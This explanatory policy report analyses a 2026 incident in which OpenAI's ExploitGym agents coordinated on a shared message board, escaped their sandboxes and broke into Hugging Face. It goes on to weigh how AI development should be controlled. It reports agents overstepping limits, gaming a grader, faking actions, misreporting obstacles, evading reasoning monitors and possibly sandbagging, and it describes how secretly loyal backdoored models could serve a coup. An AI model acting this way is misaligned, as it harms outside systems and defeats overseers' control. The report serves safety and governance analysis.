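OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking ability with ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks. In each task, an agent must exploit a specific flaw in a program to retrieve a piece of data called a flag. OpenAI ran the agents in sandboxes designed to keep them off the internet and apart from each other. About 95% of the agents in the attack used a research model that OpenAI had trained to be very persistent. The rest used GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI offers to customers.

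The tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and some of those were probably impossible. Agents stuck on them looked for ways to cheat, and some discovered they could leave each other messages on a shared internal service. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 of them used the main message board, where they posted more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the 1,200 joined the attack.

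The agents had already worked out how to produce the flags without solving the tasks. But they believed an automated grader would read the record of their work and reject any flag obtained by cheating. They broke into Hugging Face mainly to look for clues about how this grader worked. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so they could have scored full marks by handing in the flags.

Some agents recognised that the attack was wrong. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes one agent reasoning that its task did not cover outside systems and that it should not harm real infrastructure. It paused, and another agent then told it to go ahead and gave it six minutes. At least one agent refused to take part. But of 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% joined in.

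Between 11 and 13 July the agents ran commands on 41 Hugging Face servers, took full control of at least one, collected passwords and keys, and downloaded four private collections of code. Hugging Face found no sign that they had altered its public models or datasets, but it had to rebuild machines, replace its keys and bring in outside investigators. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) lists four other services as victims, though OpenAI describes the agents' access to other companies as limited.

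The attack was a "deviation", the mildest of the three bands on Apollo Research's loss-of-control scale, because the harm fell far short of national consequences. Hugging Face reported the break-in to law enforcement before it knew who was responsible. Its chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. It is still unsettled who is liable in such a case.

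### How long OpenAI took to notice

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | Left the first message asking other agents for help, during training | Nothing known |
| 26 May | Reached the internet without permission | An OpenAI team saw some of this activity around that time |
| 27 June | Scanned OpenAI's research network | Responders traced the scan to an ExploitGym test and decided not to stop it |
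| 4–7 July | Overloaded the shared service, which they had taken over | OpenAI rebuilt the service and resumed testing |
| 8–13 July | Returned to the internet, then attacked Hugging Face | Hugging Face detected the attack and shut the agents out |
| 16–17 July | Still running inside OpenAI | Hugging Face disclosed the attack; OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | Took control of an OpenAI research cluster | A security alert led OpenAI to investigate |
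| 20 July | Lost access as OpenAI shut the tests down | OpenAI connected its agents to the attack and told Hugging Face |

OpenAI traced the attack to its agents nine days after they first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers, and a week after Hugging Face had ended it. Even then, the alert that led to this discovery was about the agents' activity on OpenAI's own network. Investigators found Hugging Face keys among the agents' files, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them because of the break-in.

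The attack had begun to fade before Hugging Face stopped it. Early on 12 July a large share of the agents, including the most important coordinators, stopped running at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues could not find out why, but OpenAI did not yet know about the attack, so the stoppage was not a response to it.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signals that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. Some of its staff knew about the message board by late June. But OpenAI says the leaders handling the 5 July incident did not know the board existed or understand what the agents' messages meant. They treated the incident as a security fault, fixed it and restarted the tests. The agents were back on the internet within about a day.

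### Other escapes in 2026

The OpenAI incident prompted Anthropic to start searching its own test records on 23 July. By the next day, it had found three cases in which Claude models had gained access to outside organisations' systems. PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* dates the earliest to April, so Anthropic had missed it for about three months. The agents' instructions described a fictional scenario, and the agents may have believed they were working through one.

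On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute reported that, during one of its tests, Claude Mythos 5 had taken a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet. The institute had given the model internet access on purpose, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

For comparison, the American firm Frontier Security was testing the defensive skills of Kimi K3, a model anyone can download, when K3 found that it could reach the internet, looked up the answers on the code-sharing site GitHub and used them. Business Standard reports that K3 did not hack anyone.

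| Test | Safeguards | Isolation | What happened outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's research model and GPT-5.6 Sol | Lowered on purpose | In place, but the agents got around it | Agents broke into Hugging Face and used other services |
| Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and a research model | Filters and monitoring off; safety training kept | Set up wrongly in a testing partner's system | Agents entered three organisations' systems |
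| Claude Mythos 5, tested by the UK institute | Cyber safeguards off | Internet access given on purpose | The model took unauthorised actions |
| Kimi K3, tested by Frontier Security | As released | Set up wrongly, so that requests could go out | The model copied answers |

K3 did the least damage of the four, but this is weak evidence that open models are safer. K3 is weaker at hacking than the best American models, and it found what it needed without attacking anything. The test also involved only one firm's setup, whereas OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents for days. Like the others, K3 will go outside a test to pass it, and anyone who downloads it gets a model that behaves this way.

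### Few people, many agents

Wide release played no part in the Hugging Face attack. Only a small number of OpenAI staff used the research model, and they had strong reasons to prevent the attack. Anyone who judged the danger by the number of users would have expected almost none.

The number of running agents is a better guide, and the earlier formula works if we count running copies instead of users. But it understates the harm here because these agents did not act independently. An agent that found a way out could tell the others, and some agents then organised the work of hundreds.

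The versions inside OpenAI were also more dangerous than the ones it sells. They ran without the filters that block hacking requests, the product's instructions to stay within bounds, or a second model to review risky actions. OpenAI let some agents work on a task for much longer than its products allow, and those that worked longer were more likely to join the message board.

After the attack, OpenAI tested how often a model would compromise computers outside its task. It reports that using the product's instructions and software could cut the rate more than a hundredfold. If so, 1,000 agents in the test setup were about as risky as 100,000 in the product setup. The result is preliminary, and OpenAI has an interest in reassuring its customers, but it is plausible that the product setup lowers the risk.

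The trouble also began during training, before there was a finished model to release, so a rule that applies only at release would have come too late. Some agents faced tasks that they could not complete as intended, for instance because a file or tool was missing. A few succeeded by breaking the rules and were rewarded, which made the same behaviour more likely later. OpenAI found that this kind of probing became more common over one of the training runs that produced the research model.

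But the four cases are not a fair sample. All of them happened in tests, mostly hacking tests, where the agent is ordered to attack something. Testers also keep detailed records and know what to look for, while a customer whose agent logs into the wrong computer may never notice, or may choose not to tell anyone. Internal use has produced the worst known case, but we don't know how often smaller ones happen among customers.

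### The power to stop

Once OpenAI understood what had happened, it could act on every copy of the research model because all of them were on its own machines. Even so, finding them took more than a week. OpenAI blocked ExploitGym on 20 July. By 23 July it reported that it had shut down all work with that family of models and locked away the weights. Six days later it found another version and shut that down.

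OpenAI then slowed its other work because of the attack and early evidence that its next model, Astra, might be dangerously good at hacking. On 18 August, it announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. OpenAI's largest planned run was still on hold. The company later shelved the release of a further model, GPT-6.1 Astra.

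Anthropic halted all its hacking tests on 23 July, the day it found the first signs of its own incidents. According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), the company also paused the riskier parts of reinforcement learning on unreleased models for several weeks. Most of that training had resumed by the end of August.

Nobody could have done this for a model with published weights, such as K3. This is the strongest safety argument for keeping a model with a single controller.

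But a controller can only use this power after it notices a problem, and Hugging Face noticed this one before OpenAI did. OpenAI now requires automated monitoring of the reasoning and actions of its more capable models in all reinforcement learning and tests that involve tools. It says the new system would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. But OpenAI improved its detection methods after studying this attack, so the claim is a poor guide to how well they would catch a different one. The monitoring also adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers.

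A developer that pauses voluntarily can resume whenever it likes. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, called the pause a positive sign and argued that developers should take enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, whether by choice or because they have to. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) points out that nothing guarantees they will, and that market pressure will affect how long such efforts last. It also lists several senior safety staff who had recently left OpenAI.

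### The case against secret development

More than a year before the attack, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, warned about powerful systems that stay inside a developer. In *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025), he argued that if a company built AGI in secret, only a small group of insiders would know enough to judge whether they could control it. AGI here means AI that can do any intellectual work at least as well as the best human experts. These insiders would be in a hurry and would want to believe their methods worked, and scientists elsewhere could not point out their mistakes. He also objected to giving so few people so much power without the public's knowledge.

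*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), by Stix, Pistillo, Sastry and colleagues at Apollo Research, focuses on how developers use models before release. A company may use its best system to speed up its own AI research. If that system has goals its makers did not intend, it could interfere with the training of its successors, and outsiders might not know how capable it had become. The researchers recommend checking models for deceptive behaviour before using them internally, setting rules on who may use a model and for what, and telling governments about the most important capabilities and risks.

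The July attack fits part of this argument. A small group was using a model unknown to the public, the model misbehaved for weeks, and an outside company caught it. Training had also unintentionally made the behaviour worse. But OpenAI's failure was only partly due to secrecy from the public, because the information also didn't reach the right people inside the company. More outside reviewers would have helped only if they had seen the early reports and been able to stop the tests.

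The argument also supports mainly disclosure, which does not require wide access. A developer can tell outsiders what a model can do, how it has misbehaved and what safeguards it has, while letting only its own staff run the model. Rivals may learn something useful from this, and a detailed account of an attack may help somebody repeat it. But these risks are much smaller than those of publishing a dangerous model, and a developer can limit them by showing the details only to inspectors.

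Open weights make it much easier for outsiders to test a model. Frontier Security could test K3 and publish the result without Moonshot's permission. Wijk and colleagues could not run OpenAI's research model because the company had cut off access to it after the attack. They had to judge its behaviour from records of its past actions.

### Many careless operators

The reply to the argument from secrecy is that publishing a model makes thousands of organisations responsible for containing it, many of them less careful than OpenAI. Each would have to set up its own sandboxes, monitor its agents and recognise the early signs. OpenAI had a security team and advanced warning systems, and it still took nine days. A small company running a downloaded model might find out only when a victim contacted it.

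Suppose, using invented numbers, that 5,000 organisations run agents based on an open model, and that each has a one-in-500 chance per year of letting them attack an outsider. That makes ten attacks a year on average. A single developer can change its procedures in one meeting, but halving this total would mean reaching thousands of operators and getting them to be twice as careful, which is harder.

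For now, cost limits how bad such accidents can get. The July attack grew out of tests with tens of thousands of agents, some with budgets for several days of work, which few careless operators could afford. But smaller groups of agents can still do harm, as Anthropic's cases suggest. OpenAI expects open models to reach comparable abilities soon, which would make careless operators a much more serious problem than K3 accessing GitHub.

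### What outsiders can check

OpenAI let Wijk and colleagues work on its premises for six days. They studied the messages and about 1,300 records of what individual agents had done and thought. This is much more than outsiders usually see, and it is the reason we know how many agents took part and what they were trying to do.

OpenAI still set the limits of the inquiry, which concentrated on the week to 13 July and seven agreed questions. It did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate or how well the company responded. OpenAI could remove any non-public information, although the investigators state that the report discloses any removal important to their conclusions. They took no payment, but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They also admit that they considered the risk that developers would stop inviting investigators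 when making some decisions about wording.

The evidence also had weaknesses. The investigators had so much to read that they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, for most of it. They did not catch the model lying, but could not rule it out. In at least 96 of the records, agents had faked some of their own actions. All the fakes the investigators found were small trials aimed at fooling the grader, but better fakes would have been harder to spot.

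A commenter on the version of *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior* posted to the forum LessWrong criticised OpenAI's terms as far too restrictive. The commenter wanted investigators to have the access and independence of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air crashes, and suggested that the law should require this after serious incidents. METR also proposes more than OpenAI allowed it. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants investigators to establish which training caused the behaviour and whether the developer's fixes would work. That could take weeks or months. Anthropic plans to invite METR to review its own incidents, according to *Anthropic has some alignment problems*.

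Inspectors could check simpler things more often. They could ask how many agents a developer is running, what those agents can reach, which safeguards are off, and what staff did about each alert. Such a check at OpenAI in early July would have revealed the 27 June decision to let the test continue. Inspectors could also use computing records to confirm that a developer had paused a training run.

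Some of the best evidence came from the victim, Hugging Face, which had a log of more than 17,000 of the attackers' actions. OpenAI did not control that log. When the agents later took over OpenAI's own research cluster, there was no outside victim to keep such a log, and METR's inquiry did not cover the takeover.

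## The proposal to keep advanced AI in one government-led project

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress, called for a government programme like the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. The programme would aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as good as people at all mental work. This was the first of 32 recommendations in the commission's *2024 Report to Congress*, according to MeriTalk.

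The Commission wanted the United States to reach AGI before China, and its recommendation did not mention safety. The recommendation also did not clearly ask for a single project, since it proposed long-term contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. Others have taken the Manhattan Project comparison further and considered putting all advanced AI development under one government-led body. That would be the narrowest form of control short of stopping development, because that body would decide who could use the most capable models and for what.

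The US government has not created such a project. President Trump launched the Genesis Mission in November 2025 and compared it to the Manhattan Project, but the mission's purpose is to give scientists better AI tools, and companies still develop their own models. In October 2026, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence (Fortune, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026).

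The force coordinates the government's dealings with AI companies and does not build models. Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI* reports that the force has 120 days to assess AI's risks and opportunities and recommend what the federal government should do. Clayton's view that "the risk of not being first is high" is close to the Commission's. The government can also control access to a model without owning it, as it did with its June export-control order against Anthropic.

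### What one project could prevent

A single project would leave thieves with fewer targets. If each of five developers has a 10% chance per year of having its weights stolen, the chance of at least one theft in a year is 41%. For one project with the same security, it is 10%. A government could also provide counter-intelligence and background checks that a company cannot easily arrange.

Merging the developers would also end the race between them. A company that delays a model for more testing may lose customers to a rival that doesn't. A single project could spend longer on testing, and if it found a serious fault, its pause would cover all of the country's advanced AI, whereas OpenAI's pause in August covered only OpenAI. The merger would remove the unilateralist's curse among the developers too.

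But an American project could not stop Moonshot AI or Z.ai from publishing model weights in China. Having one controller also would not have prevented the Hugging Face attack, since OpenAI already controlled every copy of its research model and did not notice the attack in time. A government could require better monitoring whether the models were controlled by one project or five companies.

### Keeping dangerous AI from terrorists

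In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want to keep the most dangerous AI away from terrorists without creating a single project. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. They argue that threats can restrain powerful states, which have a lot to lose, but are less reliable against terrorists. Governments therefore have to limit what terrorists can obtain, as they do with enriched uranium. Even hostile governments can cooperate on this because none benefits if terrorists get such weapons.

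They would let a technology spread widely if it mainly helps defenders, but restrict it if it mainly helps attackers and could cause a catastrophe. They put engineered viruses in the restricted group because a virus can spread faster than scientists can develop a cure. They also include attacks on power and water systems, which may run unpatched software for years. Programs that update often, such as the Chrome browser, are easier to defend.

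The plan would control chips, weights and hosted models. Sellers of advanced chips would need licences that identify each buyer, and the chips could check their own location and switch off if smuggled abroad. Developers would protect their weights against terrorists and disloyal staff. For hosted models, the plan relies on safeguards, identity checks and compulsory government testing. It also includes an international ban on publishing the weights of any model as capable as an expert virologist.

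Hendrycks and his co-authors do not expect developers to secure model weights against the most capable states. Doing so could take years and force out many of the Chinese researchers American AI companies depend on. They think publishing the weights may be far more dangerous than having a rival superpower steal them, because terrorists would get them too.

Chip controls would do more to stop a terrorist group from training a leading model than from running a published one. Training takes tens of thousands of chips, but a group could rent enough chips to run a published model such as Kimi K3.1 Pro. The plan therefore depends on nobody publishing the most dangerous weights, which requires China's agreement. China's draft export rules for hacking tools show that it has similar worries about AI, but they are not an agreement to withhold general-purpose models. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge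 that nonproliferation isn't a permanent solution. It gives governments time to strengthen infrastructure and stockpile protective equipment.

They also argue that wide access could make loss of control more likely, because one person telling a capable agent without safeguards to survive and spread might be enough to cause it. Their example is ChaosGPT, an attempt that achieved nothing, so the argument is about future systems.

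### How a few people could seize power

Keeping AI from terrorists does not protect the public from the people who control it. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that systems more capable than people could let a very small group, or even one person, take over a country, including an established democracy.

So far, nobody has been able to seize power without help. Senior Soviet officials tried in August 1991 and failed within three days, partly because an elite unit refused to storm the Russian parliament. Sufficiently advanced AI could do the work of people who might refuse such orders.

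| What a plotter needs | People who could refuse | What could replace them |
|---|---|---|
| Force | Soldiers and police | Autonomous drones and robots |
| Information about opponents | Intelligence officers and informers | AI that reads messages and watches cameras |
| A working government | Civil servants | AI agents that handle payments, permits and records |
| Plans and technical skill | Advisers, engineers and hackers | Copies of the most capable model |

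A leader could replace these people one office at a time and say it was to save money. Each step might be a sensible reform. But a human officer can refuse an illegal order, while an AI system will refuse only if someone has trained it to, and whoever controls the system may be able to retrain it. Once AI had replaced enough of the people who might refuse, the leader could ignore an election result or a court ruling.

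A plotter who lacks formal authority but controls training could instead make a model secretly loyal. He would add training examples that teach it to serve him under particular conditions and behave normally otherwise. Testers who didn't know the conditions could approve it. Armed forces and ministries would then start using the model, and copies of it might help train their next systems and pass the loyalty on. The plotter would wait until enough copies were in important positions.

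The first part of this has some experimental support. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write secure code when told that the year was 2023 and to insert flaws when told that it was 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour. However, responding to a date is much simpler than serving a person's interests in situations nobody has planned for, so the experiment doesn't show that anyone could build a model that would carry out a coup.

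The third route is exclusive access. The head of an AI project might be able to use a new model for months before anyone outside the project could. He could ask it for plans to discredit his opponents, ways to break into their computers, or designs for new weapons. His advantage would grow if the model could also do AI research. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine 10,000 copies of an AI that does this research, each working 100 times as fast as a person, and suppose that together the copies speed up progress tenfold. A three-month lead would then equal two and a half years of progress at the old speed.

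Using AI in a coup would also increase the risk of losing control of the AI. A plotter who had replaced human staff with AI would have few people left to check what the systems were doing. The systems might have goals of their own, or might already be secretly loyal to someone else.

### Fewer holders, more power for each

The risk of attacks by the public grows with the number of people who have the model. The risk of a seizure of power depends on both the number of people who could attempt it and the strength of everyone who could resist.

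In an example with invented numbers, the heads of five equally capable AI projects each have a one-in-1,000 chance per year of attempting a coup. An attempt succeeds one time in 100 because the other four projects can expose or oppose it, so the total risk of a successful coup is 0.005% a year. If the five merged into one project whose head was just as trustworthy but faced no comparable AI, and an attempt then succeeded half the time, the risk would be 0.05% a year. That is ten times higher, even though only one person could make the attempt instead of five. The conclusion depends on whether rivals would really resist.

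The strongest protection against a coup may come from a handful of independent organisations with comparable AI and enough chips to run it. That does not require giving everyone the weights. A million people with home computers could not match a government's data centres, and a few of them might use the model to make a weapon. The signatories of July's open-weights letter worried about relying on a few suppliers, and a single project would leave only one.

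Hosted access is a weak protection here because the controller can withdraw it. A parliament that relied on the government's AI could lose it on the first day of a coup. To be sure of keeping access, the parliament would need a copy of the weights on its own machines, which would be one more copy that someone could steal.

### One Western project or several

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) compares one project with several in detail. Forethought finds it very unclear which is better, but its best guess is that one project would probably do more harm than good because it would concentrate power. Forethought also published *AI-Enabled Coups*, so the two are not independent support for this view.

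Forethought accepts that a single project would reduce racing within the West but doubts it would do so by much. Teams inside the project might still compete, and regulation could slow companies down even if they stayed separate. Competition can also improve safety when companies look for faults in each other's models. This happened in June, when Amazon researchers reported a jailbreak of Anthropic's Fable 5, although Amazon is also one of Anthropic's partners.

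The effect on the race with China is harder to predict. Suppose American companies would reach AGI in four years and China in five. If the companies pooled their chips and finished in three, the lead would grow from one year to two, and the project could spend part of the extra year on safety. But if China responded with a project of its own and finished in three and a half years, the lead would shrink to six months. A merged project might also be slower than the companies because of bureaucracy and a narrower range of ideas.

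Hendrycks and colleagues expect a more violent response. They argue that China would see an American attempt to monopolise advanced AI as a threat to its survival, whether the attempt succeeded or the Americans lost control of the system. China would therefore try to stop the project, first through spying and secret sabotage, then perhaps through open cyberattacks or missile strikes on data centres. Building the data centres underground would take three to five times as long and still would not keep out hackers or disloyal staff. They call this threat of sabotage between rivals "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and think it would deter either side from trying for a monopoly.

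This is a good argument against announcing a plan to dominate the world, but a weaker argument against a single project itself. Private data centres are also easy to find and attack, and China might feel equally threatened if one American company were close to reaching the same goal. Nobody has tested whether such threats would deter a government, or whether a rival's spies would notice a dangerous project in time.

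It is also unclear whether a single project would be more secure. It would have fewer systems to protect and more money to spend on security, but it would be a more valuable target. In the earlier example, the single project would lose its advantage over the five developers if the attention it attracted raised its yearly chance of theft from 10% to 41%. The original Manhattan Project was secret and closely guarded, yet the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave its bomb designs to the Soviet Union. Forethought thinks the US government could protect several projects or require them to protect themselves, though it admits it lacks expertise in security.

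Forethought lists several ways its conclusion could be wrong. Strong enough security might be possible only in a single project, regulation might fail to slow competing companies, or China might be unable to speed up. Someone might also design a single project that could not abuse its power, although Forethought has not seen a convincing plan for one. The conclusion also depends on how likely AI is to escape human control. Forethought puts the chance of such a catastrophe below 10% and says many others put it higher. Those people have more reason to accept some risk of dictatorship in exchange for more time to make AI safe.

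Some supporters answer that a single project is inevitable, so it is better to design a good one now. They expect training costs to become too high for more than one developer. But if a model costs $100 billion to train and AGI brings in $250 billion, two developers could split the revenue and each make a profit. National security may lead the government to become closely involved in AI, but it can do that through contracts, as it does with aircraft manufacturers.

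### Checks on whoever is in control

Forethought suggests a single project with limited powers. It would do only the most expensive stage of training and the safety tests, then share models nearly as capable as its best with several companies, which would adapt them and sell access. This would end the domestic race to train ever larger models while preserving competition among those companies. However, the project's staff would still have the strongest model first, and somebody would have to stop them from using it. No country has tried this arrangement.

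Keeping several controllers requires preventing one of them from getting too far ahead. Forethought proposes making the leading developer sell cheap access to models almost as good as its best, and possibly also sell its competitors the weights of models trained with a tenth as much effective computing power, a measure that also counts improvements in method. The incidents of 2026 provide some evidence that organisations catch each other's failures. Hugging Face detected the attack that OpenAI had missed, and OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to discover three break-ins by its own models. But no company had to resist a government in those cases, and when the Commerce Department issued its June order, Anthropic complied the same night.

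Published rules of use would state what a model must refuse to do for anyone, including its owners and the head of government. Davidson and colleagues want these rules to forbid helping with a coup, and want developers to enforce them on their own staff. Outsiders could then notice if a developer changed a rule or a model broke one. Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance, which shows that a company can keep a rule under pressure, though it ended up in a dispute with the government. Training can make a model follow rules most of the time, but developers also run versions with fewer safeguards for testing, as OpenAI did before the Hugging Face attack. Someone plotting a coup from inside the company would use one of those versions.

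Giving courts and legislatures access to advanced AI would help them keep up with a government that uses it. A parliamentary committee could have a model search thousands of military contracts for systems that obey only the president. There is no direct evidence on how well this would work. The US cyber agency CISA is a discouraging comparison because it got access to Mythos Preview late and was short of staff. Legislators would need access, technical staff, and a supplier that the president could not order to cut them off.

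Outside audit has the most experimental evidence, at least as a way to find hidden goals. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model with a concealed aim and asked four teams to find it. The three teams that could study the weights and training data succeeded. The fourth, which could only exchange messages with the model, failed. This suggests that auditors need much deeper access than customers get. Real plotters would be harder to catch because they might remove the incriminating examples from the training data before an audit.

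An audit must also test for the right problems. In September 2026, six AI companies signed a voluntary agreement with President Trump that provides for independent auditors. According to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*, the auditors will assess whether AI systems work as their designers intended. That could uncover agents that break into other companies' computers, but a model whose designers had secretly made it loyal to themselves would pass, because it would be working as they intended.

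The auditors could also answer to several governments. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) tentatively supports a project run jointly by several countries and includes a draft treaty. Sharing control would make it harder for one country's leader to use the project against everyone else, if the other members could inspect its work and keep it running without that leader. The United States proposed international control of atomic energy in the 1946 Baruch Plan, but the Soviet Union rejected it. An agreement on AI does not look close. Cybernews reports that Trump said in September he did not want to work with President Xi Jinping on governing AI.

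## GPT-6 Astra and the reasons developers release or withhold

A developer may withhold its best system even if no government tells it to. OpenAI faced this choice several times in the autumn of 2026. It released GPT-6 Astra, which it considered dangerously good at hacking, then shelved the next version and released the one after that. It also published work by a mathematics model the public could not use.

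### From the August warning to the November release

On 7 August OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that Astra, then in development, had reached the company's highest danger level for hacking. OpenAI paused some work on the model, according to *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* (Constantin, 2026).

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two thresholds for dangerous abilities, High and Critical. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases a model that reaches High. A model that reaches Critical also requires safeguards during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it. An internal group recommends what to do, the company's leaders decide, and a committee of the board oversees them.

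By 1 September OpenAI had concluded that Astra was Critical. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. In one test, Astra escaped a hardened browser's sandbox and ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a file.

OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks to strengthen its safeguards. In the company's jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests for forbidden hacking help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Refusals alone would not stop a patient attacker. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, ten attempts would give a 59% chance of at least one success. OpenAI therefore also uses classifiers and monitoring.

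The company also tested for the behaviour behind the Hugging Face attack. It gave models the hardest ExploitGym tasks and a chance to break into the surrounding systems instead of solving the tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its product safeguards, tried to break in during about half of the tests, while Astra never did. OpenAI reported Sol's rate as 56% on 1 September and 48% two days later, in *GPT-6 Astra*.

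On 3 September OpenAI gave Astra to a limited set of organisations in Daybreak, its access programme for security work. The company said paying ChatGPT customers and outside developers would get access within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). At first, only a small group of testers could use the model for advanced hacking work. OpenAI planned to extend that use to more defenders through a tier called Daybreak Blue.

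Less than four weeks later, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. The model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to Ray's *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026). The company said the model was not good enough at staying within its authorised task or at telling users what work it had done, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). OpenAI did sell a lighter model from the same generation, GPT-6.1 Sol.

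OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and the lighter GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 November. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports OpenAI's results on exploiting recent flaws in Chrome and its V8 engine. GPT-6.2 Astra ran code of its choice in 53.5% of attempts, against 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Sol reached 50.5% at a quarter of GPT-6.2 Astra's price. Within eleven weeks, OpenAI's cheaper model was better at this kind of hacking than GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had delayed in August.

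OpenAI responded by tightening the default safeguards, and it admits that both new models are less useful than GPT-6 Astra for permitted security work.

It is harder to tell whether OpenAI applied the same standard to GPT-6.2 Astra as to GPT-6.1 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's reports on its work leave out obstacles more often than GPT-6 Astra's do, which resembles one of the faults OpenAI cited for shelving GPT-6.1 Astra. The new model may still be much better than the shelved one, but outsiders would need GPT-6.1 Astra's test results to know.

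The tests may also be getting less reliable. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi quotes OpenAI's safety report, which states that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising a test than GPT-6 Astra did. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. He suspects that it recognised it was being tested on biology and did worse than it could have, whether or not it meant to. That is a guess, but a company that bases release decisions on tests has to worry about that possibility.

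### The pressure to release

An unreleased model brings in no sales, though the developer may have spent hundreds of millions of dollars to train it. OpenAI charges software developers $40 per million output tokens for GPT-6.2 Astra, so it would have to sell 12.5 trillion output tokens to recover $500 million, even if running the model cost nothing. OpenAI was also raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion when it released GPT-6.2, and investors at that valuation expect large sales.

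Rivals add to the pressure to release. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.2 in December 2025, it hoped to silence concerns that it was falling behind Google and Anthropic, according to Fortune (2025). Willison (2026) points out in *GPT‑6 Astra* that OpenAI priced that model at the same rate as Claude Fable 5. GPT-6.2 Astra was 20% cheaper and came out days before Anthropic's shares began trading.

In April 2025 OpenAI said it might "adjust" its safety requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without similar protections, as *OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025) reports. This has some logic, because strict safeguards on one product prevent less harm when attackers can use another. But if every developer had such a rule, the least careful one would set the standard for all. This resembles the unilateralist's curse, except that the cautious developers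 know the risk and accept it to keep their customers.

Some security researchers complain that the limits on Daybreak Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers who strip the safeguards from open-weight models, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026). As open-weight models improve, developers will find it harder to justify such limits on these researchers.

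Developers also want to learn from users. OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to interrupt some legitimate work at launch, including work unrelated to security, and said it would keep adjusting them. OpenAI can find many of these interruptions only when honest customers run into them.

### The pressure to withhold

Fear of misuse has mostly led OpenAI to restrict abilities instead of whole models. On 5 November it offered GPT-6 Cyber, a model specialised in security, to a limited number of customers in Daybreak Red, its tier for people who test systems by attacking them. OpenAI says GPT-6 Cyber is better than GPT-6 Astra at most security tasks, even when Astra doesn't refuse. The version of GPT-6.2 Astra that refuses fewer hacking requests was also available only to Daybreak Red customers at launch.

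Distillation gives a developer a commercial and a safety reason to hold back, since a copy trained on a model's outputs is cheap to make and may lack the original's safeguards. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* describes efforts to protect the model's private reasoning, the intermediate steps it writes before answering. These steps are valuable for training because they can contain information the answer leaves out.

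In OpenAI's tests, automated attackers recovered this reasoning 54.0% of the time from GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2% from GPT-6.2 Astra. At the lower rate, a million attempts would still yield 2,000 sets of reasoning. The competitor could also train on the ordinary answers, which every customer can see, and only keeping the model private would prevent that.

Computing power is limited too, and a chip that serves customers can't be used for research at the same time. At GPT-6 Astra's launch price of $50 per million output tokens, chips that produce 100 billion tokens a day could earn $5 million a day. A developer that keeps those chips for its own research gives up that income. A shortage of chips may explain some of OpenAI's choices. For example, subscribers who pay $200 a month get its fastest mode only with GPT-6.2 Sol, while those who pay $500 also get it with Astra.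 But this could be ordinary pricing, and OpenAI did not mention a lack of chips when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra.

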